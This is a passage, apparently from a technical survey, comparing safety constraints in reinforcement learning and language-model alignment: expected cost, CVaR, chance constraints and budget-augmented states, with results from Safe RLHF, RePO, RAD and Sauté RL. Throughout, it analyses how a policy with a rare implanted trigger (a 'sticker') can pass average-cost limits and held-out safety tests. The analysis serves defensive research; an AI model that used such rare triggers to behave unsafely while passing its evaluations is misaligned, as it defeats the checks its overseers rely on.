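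Constraining expected cost also limits which rare violations are worth committing. Suppose the sticker appears with probability p, and a violation in those episodes adds r to the reward and M to the cost. Committing it changes the objective by p(r − λM), where λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. This change is positive only if r exceeds λM, however rare the sticker is. If λ is 0.08, a violation with a cost of 1,000 would have to earn more than 80 units of reward. The constraint may permit a very large M, but an optimised policy commits the violation only if the reward outweighs this penalty. However, the training signal against the violation weakens as p falls.

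With neural networks, algorithms must estimate all of these quantities from samples, so the exact results become approximate. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, CPO, recomputes the Lagrange multiplier from scratch at every update and restricts how much the policy can change. They proved a bound on how far each update can exceed the cost limit, and in their experiments the cost settled close to it. Ray and colleagues later ran CPO on 18 Safety Gym tasks, where its average excess over the limit was still 59% of an unconstrained algorithm's. Two Lagrangian algorithms cut the excess to 2–3%, but earned only 24% and 33% of the unconstrained reward, compared with CPO's 78%. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) attributes CPO's overshooting to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint taking effect only near the limit.

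### From every response to the average response

*Safe RLHF* trains a language model with separate reward and cost models. Dai and colleagues first write the safety constraint as C ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model might generate. They then limit the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every response is safe. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so a single harmful response is enough to violate the strict constraint. Training can estimate the average cost from sampled responses, as it does the average reward, and the Lagrangian method can combine the two into a single score.

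The relaxed constraint requires the average cost to be below zero by an adjustable margin. Dai and colleagues intend this margin to control the probability of harmful responses. They trained the model in three rounds, and from the second round on, researchers attacked it and added to the training set the prompts that exposed weaknesses. This resembles Christiano's low-stakes setting, in which retraining on new data corrects earlier mistakes.

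However, harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts, at costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint although half of its responses are unsafe. With these two costs, up to two thirds of the responses could be unsafe. A margin of 5 would lower that share to a third, but the share depends as much on how low the cost model scores harmless answers as on the margin.

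Peng and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They selected prompts on which a language model, Alpaca-7B, already had an average cost below zero although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with Safe RLHF helped little, and about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe near the end. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds. Their own method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), left only a few unsafe responses per batch.

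They also compared finished models, trained from Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B, on held-out prompts. The comparison included SACPO, which fits a model directly to preference data instead of using reinforcement learning. They counted a response as unsafe if its learned cost was above zero. They separately used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge responses to a largely different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe by cost model | Unsafe by GPT-4o |
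|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Fine-tuning only | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

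Both Safe RLHF models satisfy the average constraint by a wide margin, yet the same cost model classifies 9% and 23% of their responses as unsafe. The comparison with RePO is harder to interpret because the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF was a public release and, for Llama, Peng and colleagues used a lower learning rate with Safe RLHF than with RePO. The scores also come from the cost model that guided training. GPT-4o's ratings likewise placed RePO first for safety, but for Alpaca they differed from the cost model's by placing SACPO second, ahead of Safe RLHF, despite SACPO's higher average cost.

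### Counting only the harm

RePO replaces each cost C with its positive part, C⁺ = max(C, 0). In the example with two prompts, the costs become 0 and 5, and their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. If the average of C⁺ is zero, responses are safe with probability 1, because no negative costs remain to cancel positive ones. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that their formulation is equivalent to the strict constraint on every response.

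The proof, however, lets the penalty λ grow without limit. In practice their algorithm raises λ in proportion to the average of C⁺, never lowers it, and stops at a cap, which they set to 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. With λ fixed at its cap, the algorithm maximises

E[R] − λE[C⁺],

leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the best policy for this objective has an average C⁺ of b. No other policy with an average C⁺ of b or less can earn more reward, since it would then score higher on the objective as well. The policy is therefore also the solution of an expected-cost problem with non-negative costs and a budget of b. Rectification removes the subsidy from harmless responses, but at any finite λ a triggered cost of up to b/p still fits within the average.

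Pandit and colleagues also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the average cost, giving max(E[C] − d, 0). On the two prompts with costs of −10 and +5 and a budget of zero, that penalty is zero. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so costs cannot be negative, but low scores can still offset high ones. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, scores of 0.05 and 0.9 average 0.475 and would pass. They acknowledge that the method enforces safety only on average, but argue that enforcing it on every response would make training focus on the single worst violation and become brittle.

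### What a unit of cost measures

The argument about total harm assumed that cost is proportional to harm, and learned costs are not. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators label each response as safe or unsafe and say which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. The cost model is trained so that the probability of ranking response y as more harmful than response z is

1/(1 + exp(−(C(y) − C(z)))).

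Suppose annotators judge a detailed poison recipe to be more harmful than a vague one in 99 comparisons out of 100. The best-fitting difference in cost is ln 99, or about 4.6, which measures how reliably people agree on the ranking. If the vague recipe has a cost of 5, the detailed one has a cost of 9.6, less than twice as much, even if only the detailed recipe could kill anyone. Annotators also never compare a response about shoplifting with one about nerve gas, so the comparisons do not determine how much higher the second response's cost should be. The safety labels establish only that both costs should be above zero.

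Pandit and colleagues found that the labels do not always keep the cost of a safe response below zero. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push that cost above zero. The Safe RLHF cost model also reacts to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the model gave a reply that recommended calling a locksmith a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe.

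Their alternative, a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, scores that reply at 0.05. But the cost it assigns cannot exceed 1, however harmful the response is. If the classifier is confident, the average cost is close to the share of responses that are unsafe, and a limit on that average works much like a chance constraint. The simulated robots have the same problem, because an unsafe step adds 1 to the cost whatever the consequences. Suppose the robot that injures somebody in one episode out of 1,000 does so in a single step and is otherwise safe. Its average cost under that scoring is 0.001, well within the limit.

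A defender of expected cost can reply that the developers should correct the scale and keep the constraint. This is sound in principle, but it makes the average much harder to measure. Even with an injury scored at 1,000,000, about 90% of 100-episode tests would contain no injury.

### Confidence about the mean

The high-confidence version of Safe RLHF is designed for this kind of uncertainty. It tests the finished model against an upper confidence bound on its average cost. Chittepu and colleagues calculate the bound with Student's t-test, adding a margin to the sample average based on the spread of the sampled costs. In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, every model the method returned met the limit on a large held-out dataset. A method that failed 10% of the time would go 30 trials without a failure about 4% of the time. In single trials at each of five limits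 between 0 and −12, the high-confidence method met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the strictest two.

A model with a rare trigger can still pass such a test. Suppose costs lie between −20 and 20, and a model averages −5 on 4,000 test prompts, as many as Chittepu and colleagues reserved for testing in the second experiment. Hoeffding's inequality, which they offer as an alternative to the t-test, gives a margin of about 0.7 at 90% confidence, so the model passes a limit of zero. If its cost rose from −5 to 20 on one prompt in 1,000, its average would rise by only 0.025, and it would still pass.

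Their t-test assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed, which can be badly wrong when a few rare costs are huge. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but its margin is proportional to the range of possible costs. Reducing the margin to 25, the robot's entire budget, takes about 1,800 episodes if costs are capped at 1,000, and about 1.8 billion if they can reach 1,000,000. A low cap makes the average easy to certify, but it also leaves out most of the cost of the disasters that would raise an uncapped average.

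Another difficulty is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels, so the data do not determine which responses have costs below zero. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the differences between costs, and therefore the fit to the data, unchanged. The guarantee also requires prompts after release to follow the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that prompts that were rare in training may become common.

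## The case for constraining the tail

An average covers many episodes, but a person in the robot's path meets it in only one. Those who want to constrain the tail therefore limit how often bad episodes may occur, how bad they may be, or both. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the objection to averages with a system that decides twice per episode whether to move. Each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the cost budget is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 each time has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but it moves twice and exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes.

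The excess here is only 0.05, so the example shows frequent violations rather than severe ones. Preventing them lowers the average reward considerably. The expected-cost constraint allows an average reward of 1.95. Under a chance constraint with δ = 0.1, the best policy moves once in every episode and a second time in one episode out of ten, for an average reward of 1.1. This policy has to remember whether it has already moved. Without that memory, it can move with probability at most 0.32 each time, and its average reward falls to 0.63.

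### A limit that survives some tampering

CVaR has a second definition that bears directly on adversaries. Suppose an attacker can change how often each possible episode occurs by multiplying its probability by a weight ξ. The weights must average one, so that the probabilities still add up to one, and no weight may exceed 1/α. As Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) explain in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, CVaR is the highest average cost this attacker can cause:

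CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of E[ξC], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

An attacker who can make any episode up to 1/α times as likely raises expected cost the most by applying the full increase to the worst fraction α of episodes. Those episodes then have a total probability of 1, so the expected cost becomes their average cost, which is the CVaR. A CVaR limit of d therefore keeps expected cost at or below d under every distribution in which no episode is more than 1/α times as likely as before.

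Suppose the sticker appears in 2 episodes out of 1,000, the robot violates at every step of those episodes for a cost of 1,000 each, and all other episodes cost nothing. CVaR for the worst 10% is 0.002 × 1,000/0.1 = 20, within the budget of 25. If an attacker makes the sticker ten times as common, the average cost rises from 2 to 20, which is still within budget. If the attacker puts it in 5% of episodes, the average is 50, which exceeds the budget. In general, a policy that meets the CVaR limit is guaranteed to stay within its average budget only if the trigger frequency rises from p to at most p/α. A robot that meets only the average limit has no such guarantee. If the sticker appears in 2% of episodes from the start, the average is already 20, and a tenfold increase raises it to 200.

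When p is at least α, p/α is at least one, so the guarantee covers every possible frequency. A developer who suspects a particular trigger can therefore put it in a tenth of the test episodes and limit CVaR for the worst 10%. If a trigger never occurs in the original distribution, p/α is zero and the guarantee offers no protection against it. The guarantee also limits only average cost, so a single episode can still cost 1,000. As shown earlier, an average limit of αd protects at least as well but leaves less room for evenly spread costs.

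A chance constraint gives much less protection against the same tampering. If a tenth of episodes exceed the budget, an attacker who makes those episodes ten times as likely puts every episode over budget, and the constraint doesn't limit how far over they go.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues also prove a version for an attacker who acts during the episode. This attacker multiplies the probabilities of individual moves from one state to the next, and the product of the multipliers along any path cannot exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10, so the attacker could double the probability of each of three skids in the same episode (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), but not of four (16). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) extends the result to planning under uncertainty about which model of the environment is correct, where the attacker can also shift probability between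 the candidate models.

### Turning a tail limit into a training signal

The tail that a CVaR limit constrains starts at a different point whenever the policy changes during training. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula removes the need to find that point first, because it gives CVaR as the minimum of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α over all ν.

The variable ν is a guess at where the tail begins. Raising ν slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(C > ν)/α times that amount. The two effects balance when a fraction α of episodes cost more than ν, so VaR is the best guess. Suppose ordinary episodes cost 20 and one in 1,000 costs 1,000. With α = 0.1, the expression equals 209.8 at ν = 0, falls to its minimum of 29.8 at ν = 20, and rises to 109 at ν = 100. A wrong guess can overstate CVaR but never understate it, so a policy satisfies the constraint if the expression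 is within budget for at least one ν. The algorithm can therefore adjust ν and the policy together.

Chow and colleagues combine this formula with the Lagrangian method in their work on percentile risk. In terms of reward, their algorithm looks for the policy and the ν that maximise

E[R] − λ(ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α − d).

It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Raise ν if more than a fraction α of them cost at least ν, and lower it if fewer do.
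3. Adjust the policy to make episodes with a high value of R − λ max(C − ν, 0)/α more likely.
4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise.

The algorithm adjusts ν fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest. This gives ν time to settle at the start of the tail for the current policy, and the policy time to settle for the current λ. Chow and colleagues use this difference in speeds to prove that the policy converges to a local optimum.

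The third step penalizes an episode only for its cost above ν, and each unit of that excess reduces the reward by λ/α. With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, an episode that costs 6 more than ν loses 30 units of reward.

Because this penalty depends on the total cost of the episode, Chow and colleagues add a balance to the state. Leaving discounting aside, the balance starts at ν and falls by the cost of each step. If it is negative at the end of the episode, the algorithm adds a penalty of λ/α for every unit below zero. The expected future penalty now depends only on the extended state, so a Bellman equation holds again and standard reinforcement learning methods apply. Chow and colleagues also extend the approach to chance constraints.

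### Predicting the cost distribution

Yang and colleagues estimate the tail without waiting for episodes to finish. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), trains two neural networks to predict the mean Q and the variance V of the cost still to come after each action. It then assumes that this cost follows a normal distribution, which gives

CVaR_α = Q + k√V, with k = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

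where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.1, k is about 1.76. The algorithm then limits this estimate with the Lagrangian method.

The costs of a robot with a rare trigger are far from normally distributed. With p = 0.001 and M = 1,000, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 31.6. Even if the networks learned the mean and standard deviation perfectly, the formula would give a CVaR of 56 for the worst 10% of episodes, when the true value is 10. For the worst 0.1%, it would give 107 instead of 1,000. Assuming a normal distribution therefore makes the constraint too strict for a wide tail and far too lax for a narrow one. Tangri and Calliess found a similar error in two simulated tasks. A normal distribution with the measured mean and standard deviation understated the share of episodes over the limit by factors of about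 30,000 and two million.

Their own algorithm, Canary, uses the mean and the standard deviation but makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It applies the Cantelli limit, which multiplies the standard deviation by 7 at δ = 0.02, where the normal formula would multiply it by 2.4. Training needs a cost for each step, whereas the variance involves the square of the total. If the robot has accumulated a cost of y and the next step costs c, the square grows by

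(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc.

Canary treats this increase as a second cost and adds y to the state. It then makes small policy updates, as CPO does. If no small update satisfies both the Cantelli limit and the limit on the mean, it first tries to bring the mean within budget.

Tangri and Calliess compared several algorithms on three tasks, allowing at most 2% of episodes to exceed the limit. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. CVaR-CPO limits CVaR using a learned cost distribution. The table gives averages over the second half of training in 30 runs, and a run counts as compliant if its average violation rate over that period was at most 2%.

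| Task | Algorithm | Episodes over limit | Compliant runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the fewest violations on every task but earned less reward. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, 56 of its 60 runs met the chance constraint, but all 60 stayed above the Cantelli limit. Cantelli's inequality caps triggered cost only for policies that satisfy that limit, so the cap does not apply to these runs.

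### Certificates for every policy at once

Sampled episodes reveal something about the policy that produced them and much less about any other. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead compute a bound on the violation probability that holds for many policies at once. They track the remaining budget, b, and define q(s, b, h) as the probability that it will fall below zero, starting from state s at step h. If the policy takes action a there, then, again without discounting,

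q(s, b, h) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1).

At the final step, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise, and once the budget is negative it stays negative. The calculation works backwards from there. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and every cost up, which can only overstate the risk.

When the transition probabilities are unknown, as they usually are, the method samples the same number of next states for every state-action pair and works out which probabilities are compatible with each sample. At every step, it uses the compatible probabilities that make q largest. With high probability, the resulting table overstates the risk of every policy in the class under consideration. The developer can therefore choose a policy after looking at the data without invalidating the bound, which is not true of a held-out test used repeatedly.

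This sampling scheme suits rare triggers. If the sticker is part of the state, the method samples states with the sticker as often as states without it, even if the sticker rarely appears in ordinary episodes. The table also has a separate entry for each starting state, so the developer can look up a bound for episodes that begin with the sticker in view.

Certifying a low violation probability takes many samples. Lu and Yi compare the certified policy with the best one whose violation probability is below δ by a margin ρ, and their sample requirement grows with 1/ρ². Since ρ cannot exceed δ, tolerating one violation in 1,000 episodes makes 1/ρ² at least a million, and this factor applies to each state-action pair. They also prove that no method can improve on this requirement in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

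The method also requires a simulator that can start from any state, a limited number of possible next states, and a planner that can solve the certified problem, though solving it may take impractically long. A language model has too many possible prompts to give each one a row in a table. Because this is a chance constraint, the certificate does not limit how far a violating episode goes over budget.

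### Dominance for language models

For language models, Chittepu and colleagues developed Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), the approximate dominance method introduced earlier. If Q_ref(u) and Q_new(u) are the costs that a fraction u of the reference model's and the new model's responses do not exceed, the dominance gap is

G = ∫ w(u) max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

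and training requires G to be at least κ. The weights w determine which quantiles matter. Equal weights treat all of them alike, CVaR weights count only the top fraction α, and VaR weights concentrate on a single quantile. Linear, power, exponential and Wang weights (the last named after a risk measure from insurance) rise gradually towards the costliest responses. RAD estimates the quantiles from sampled responses, smooths the comparison to obtain a usable gradient, and enforces the minimum with a Lagrange multiplier.

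The reference model in the experiment was Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions. Its average cost was about zero, so Chittepu and colleagues paired κ = 10 for RAD with an average-cost limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. They trained each version three times and used the learned cost model to classify responses to held-out prompts as safe or unsafe. For HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, they used GPT-4o-mini to pick the less harmful of two models' responses. A win in the table is a prompt for which GPT-4o-mini picked the response from that row's model over the one from Safe RLHF.

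| Training | Safe responses | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
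| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

CVaR weights produced the largest share of safe responses, and the result hardly varied between the three runs. Equal weights and VaR weights did no better than Safe RLHF on this measure and varied much more between runs. This is unsurprising for equal weights, since an ideal solution then only has to lower the average cost by κ, much as Safe RLHF does.

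The HarmBench results are less clear. Equal weights and Wang weights lost slightly more comparisons than they won. The CVaR version won by less than four percentage points, while its win and loss rates each varied by about seven points between runs. Power and exponential weights lead most clearly. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and the reward model more often rated its responses as less helpful. Its average performance was worse and its tail was better, as expected from its weights. None of these models contained an implanted trigger, so the experiment measures how often ordinary training leaves unsafe responses.

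Whether RAD would restrain a trigger depends on the gaps that G leaves out, where the new model costs more than the reference. Chittepu and colleagues call these reverse violations. Let G′ be their weighted total, and let ρ_w be the weighted average of a model's quantiles, such as the mean or CVaR. Then

ρ_w(reference) − ρ_w(new) = G − G′.

A minimum for G therefore guarantees an improvement of κ only if G′ is zero, and nothing in the constraint limits G′. Concentrating the weights on the tail does not solve this. In the earlier example, the reference has a cost of 50 in every episode, and the new model has a cost of M in one episode out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. With CVaR weights for the worst 10%, G is 49.5 whatever M is. If M is 1,000, G′ is 9.5 and CVaR falls from 50 to 10. If M is 10,000, G′ is 99.5 and CVaR doubles to 100, yet the new model passes by the same margin. A direct limit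 of 50 on CVaR would reject the new model in this second case.

Language model training can also apply CVaR to each prompt separately. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, maximise the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A small network learns where the tail begins for each prompt. The model also takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is without retraining it.

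Taking CVaR separately for each prompt and then averaging protects users against an unlucky sample, but gives triggered prompts no extra weight. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the model always answers it at a cost of 1,000. CVaR for that prompt is 1,000, which adds 1 to the average over prompts, the same as under an expected-cost objective. Pooling all responses before taking the worst 10% would give 10. If the model instead has no trigger but gives a response costing 1,000 to any prompt with probability 0.001, both methods give 10.

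### How many episodes it takes

An obvious objection to CVaR is that it discards most of the data. Tetteh and Fleming's test, for example, uses ten episodes out of 100.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, study regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy over K episodes. For S states, A actions and a tail containing the worst fraction α of outcomes, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than √(SAK/α). Their own algorithm matches this rate under a continuity assumption. Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode, which implies that reaching a given accuracy for the worst 1% takes ten times as many episodes as for the worst 10%. For problems that discount later steps, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement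 Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) derives a lower bound on the number of samples that grows as 1/α², so going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by 100.

One reply is to use the data better. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, train on stored episodes from earlier policies, correct for the differences between those policies and the current one, and keep each new policy close to the stored data. In their simulations and tests on real robots, the method met the constraints after few steps and with the fewest total violations. They also argue that WCSAC can become too cautious, because many violations early in training raise the weight it puts on cost. But their method, like WCSAC, assumes that costs are normally distributed.

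Canary's use of moments can reduce the number of episodes needed in a different way. For a batch of N episodes, Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows with 1/(αN), while that of the Cantelli estimate grows with 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost. If most episodes have some cost, the Cantelli estimate stays stable however small δ is. If a robot incurs cost only when the sticker appears, f = p and this advantage disappears. Adding ordinary costs helps less than the formula suggests, because the result assumes that squared costs do not vary too much relative to their average. If the robot costs 10 in ordinary episodes and 1,000 in one out of 1,000, the ratio of the average of C⁴ to the square of the average of C² is about 830, compared with 1 for a constant cost.

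Expected-cost constraints also have this problem, since a trigger missing from the sample raises neither the measured average nor the measured CVaR. Measuring the tail takes far less sampling if suspected triggers are deliberately included, but this only helps with triggers that somebody has thought of.

CVaR reacts strongly when a triggered episode appears. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that moving an arbitrarily small share of probability to a sufficiently high cost can raise CVaR by any amount. VaR barely changes as long as that share is smaller than α. Statisticians regard such sensitivity as a weakness because a single faulty measurement can dominate the result, as could happen if a cost model misread a harmless reply. But a trigger also moves a small share of probability to a high cost, so an estimator that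 ignores such changes to resist measurement errors will also miss triggers.

### Plans that change halfway

Another objection is that CVaR is not time-consistent. A plan with the best CVaR at the start of an episode may no longer have the best CVaR halfway through, even if everything has gone as expected.

Suppose the robot finds an empty corridor in 90% of episodes and passes through at no cost. In the other 10% the corridor is crowded, and the robot must choose between a detour that always costs 24 and a shortcut that costs 200 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. At the start, CVaR for the worst 10% of episodes equals the average cost in a crowded corridor, which is 24 with the detour and 20 with the shortcut, so the robot plans to take the shortcut. Once it reaches a crowded corridor and recalculates CVaR for the worst 10% of the remaining possible outcomes, the shortcut's CVaR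 is 200 and the detour's is 24, so it switches to the detour.

According to Shapiro and Li, this problem is general. In a broad class of risk measures that includes CVaR, only the mean and the maximum can be written as a chain of risk measures from the same class, one for each stage.

The simplest reply is to hold the robot to its original plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) calls this the precommitted approach and explains how to follow it by adjusting α as the robot goes. The crowded corridor has a probability of 0.1 and makes up the entire tail, so the robot should raise α from 0.1 to 1 when it gets there and compare plain averages. The averages, 20 and 24, favour the shortcut again. The balance that Chow and colleagues add to the state serves the same purpose without changing α.

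Chow, Tamar and colleagues built a planning algorithm on the adjustment of α and presented it as finding the best policies for all starting values of α at once. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that a single policy based on the state and the adjusted α cannot always be optimal for every starting value. In a small example, starting values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same adjusted α of 0.5, but each requires a different action there. A developer therefore has to choose a starting α before looking for a policy.

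Shapiro and Li reply differently. For any policy that no other policy beats in every outcome, they construct risk measures for the later stages under which the policy remains optimal. Consistency therefore depends on which later risk measures are chosen. But they build these measures around outcomes in which the given policy does at least as well as other policies, so the measures do not set an independent safety limit for the second half of an episode.

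Nested CVaR avoids the inconsistency by applying CVaR at every stage, with the same α, to the next stage's risk scores. For the robot, it scores the shortcut at 200 from the start, although a cost of 200 occurs in only one episode out of 100. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives an example of excessive caution, in which a nested planner accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

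The two approaches protect against different attackers. The original plan holds up against an attacker who can make crowded corridors ten times as common, because every corridor is then crowded and the shortcut has an average cost of 20. If the attacker can also make a collision ten times as likely once the robot is in the corridor, the shortcut has a cost of 200 every time, and only nested CVaR accounts for this. Nested CVaR requires more data, however. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) proves that when α is small, some problems require a very large number of samples with any algorithm.

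## The case for allowing no violations

Any limit on the tail still allows violations if their trigger is rare enough. The alternative is to require every episode to stay within the budget, however improbable the episode is, so that an adversary gains nothing by making the trigger rarer.

If every possible episode is within the budget of 25, an attacker also can't push the average cost over budget by making the worst episodes more common, however much their probabilities increase. A CVaR limit on the worst 10% of episodes protects the average only against an attacker who makes episodes up to ten times as likely.

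Where any violation is unacceptable, developers can set the budget to zero. An average limit and an almost-sure limit are then equivalent, because non-negative costs can average zero only if they are zero at every step with probability one. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe avoiding dangerous states as a special case of both kinds of limit. The two limits differ on tasks with small, unavoidable costs, because the budget must then be above zero.

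### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn the almost-sure constraint into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". Leaving discounting aside, the method has five steps:

1. Start each episode with a balance z equal to the budget d.
2. After every action, subtract its cost from z.
3. Show z to the policy along with its usual observations.
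4. Pay the normal reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, replace the reward of every remaining step with a penalty of −n.
5. Train the policy with any standard algorithm, using a large n.

The robot uses the balance to judge how careful to be. It can clip a hazard when it has 20 left, but not when it has nothing left. Because costs are never negative, a balance that falls below zero stays there, so checking it at every step is equivalent to checking the total at the end.

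The guarantee is exact when the penalty is infinite. Any positive probability of overspending would then make the expected penalty infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within budget with probability one. For a finite penalty n, Sootla and colleagues prove that a Bellman equation holds and that the optimal value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. They caution that the policy for a large n may still be a poor approximation in some settings.

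### What a finite penalty leaves open

With a finite penalty, rarity can matter again. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 and a detour earns 6, but in one episode out of 1,000 the robot skids on the shortcut, uses up its budget, and then incurs penalties totaling N. The shortcut's average is 9.99 − 0.001N, so it remains the better choice until N exceeds 3,990. If the robot skids in one episode out of a million, N has to exceed almost four million. A violation that the robot chooses after seeing the sticker is easier to deter because, as with a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty only has to exceed the extra reward from violating.

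The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the overrun. Once the budget is used up, every remaining step incurs a penalty of n whatever the robot does, so it has no reason to stop at a cost of 26 instead of continuing to 1,000. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) makes the penalty proportional to cost. An episode within budget keeps its full reward, and an episode over budget loses λ times its entire cost.

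They prove that an infinite λ is equivalent to a worst-case constraint, and they bound what a finite λ allows. Let R* be the best average reward without any constraint, and R₀ the best that a policy can earn without ever exceeding the budget. The policy that earns R₀ pays no penalty, so the best policy for the penalised problem must score at least R₀. Its reward before penalties is at most R*, so its average penalty is at most R* − R₀. For a robot that exceeds its budget only when the sticker appears,

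λpM ≤ R* − R₀.

This bound has the same form as the limit from an expected-cost constraint. With R* = 10, R₀ = 6 and λ = 1, it permits an M of 4,000 at p = 0.001. To rule out every overrun at that frequency, λ has to be 160, and at p = 0.00001 it has to be 16,000.

In practice, raising the penalty does not always help. Sootla and colleagues tried different values of n on a task of balancing a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some of them back. They attribute this to numerical problems in training, since the task's own costs lie between zero and one. The differences were small, however.

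Their other experiments mostly favour the method. They trained with five random seeds and generally tested each policy on 100 episodes. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms modified this way never went over budget in a test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of the same three did. On the double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian algorithm met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. When Sootla and colleagues hid the balance from their policy, it became too cautious and left part of the budget unused.

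The results were weaker in Safety Gym, where a few episodes exceeded the budget and in a few others the robot sacrificed task performance to preserve its budget. Training with the budget in the state has also had problems on other navigation tasks. Even a test with no violations would be weak evidence that the constraint holds with "probability one", because a violation that occurs in one episode out of 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 test episodes. Sootla and colleagues also say that their method does not prevent violations during training.

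### Why randomising stops helping

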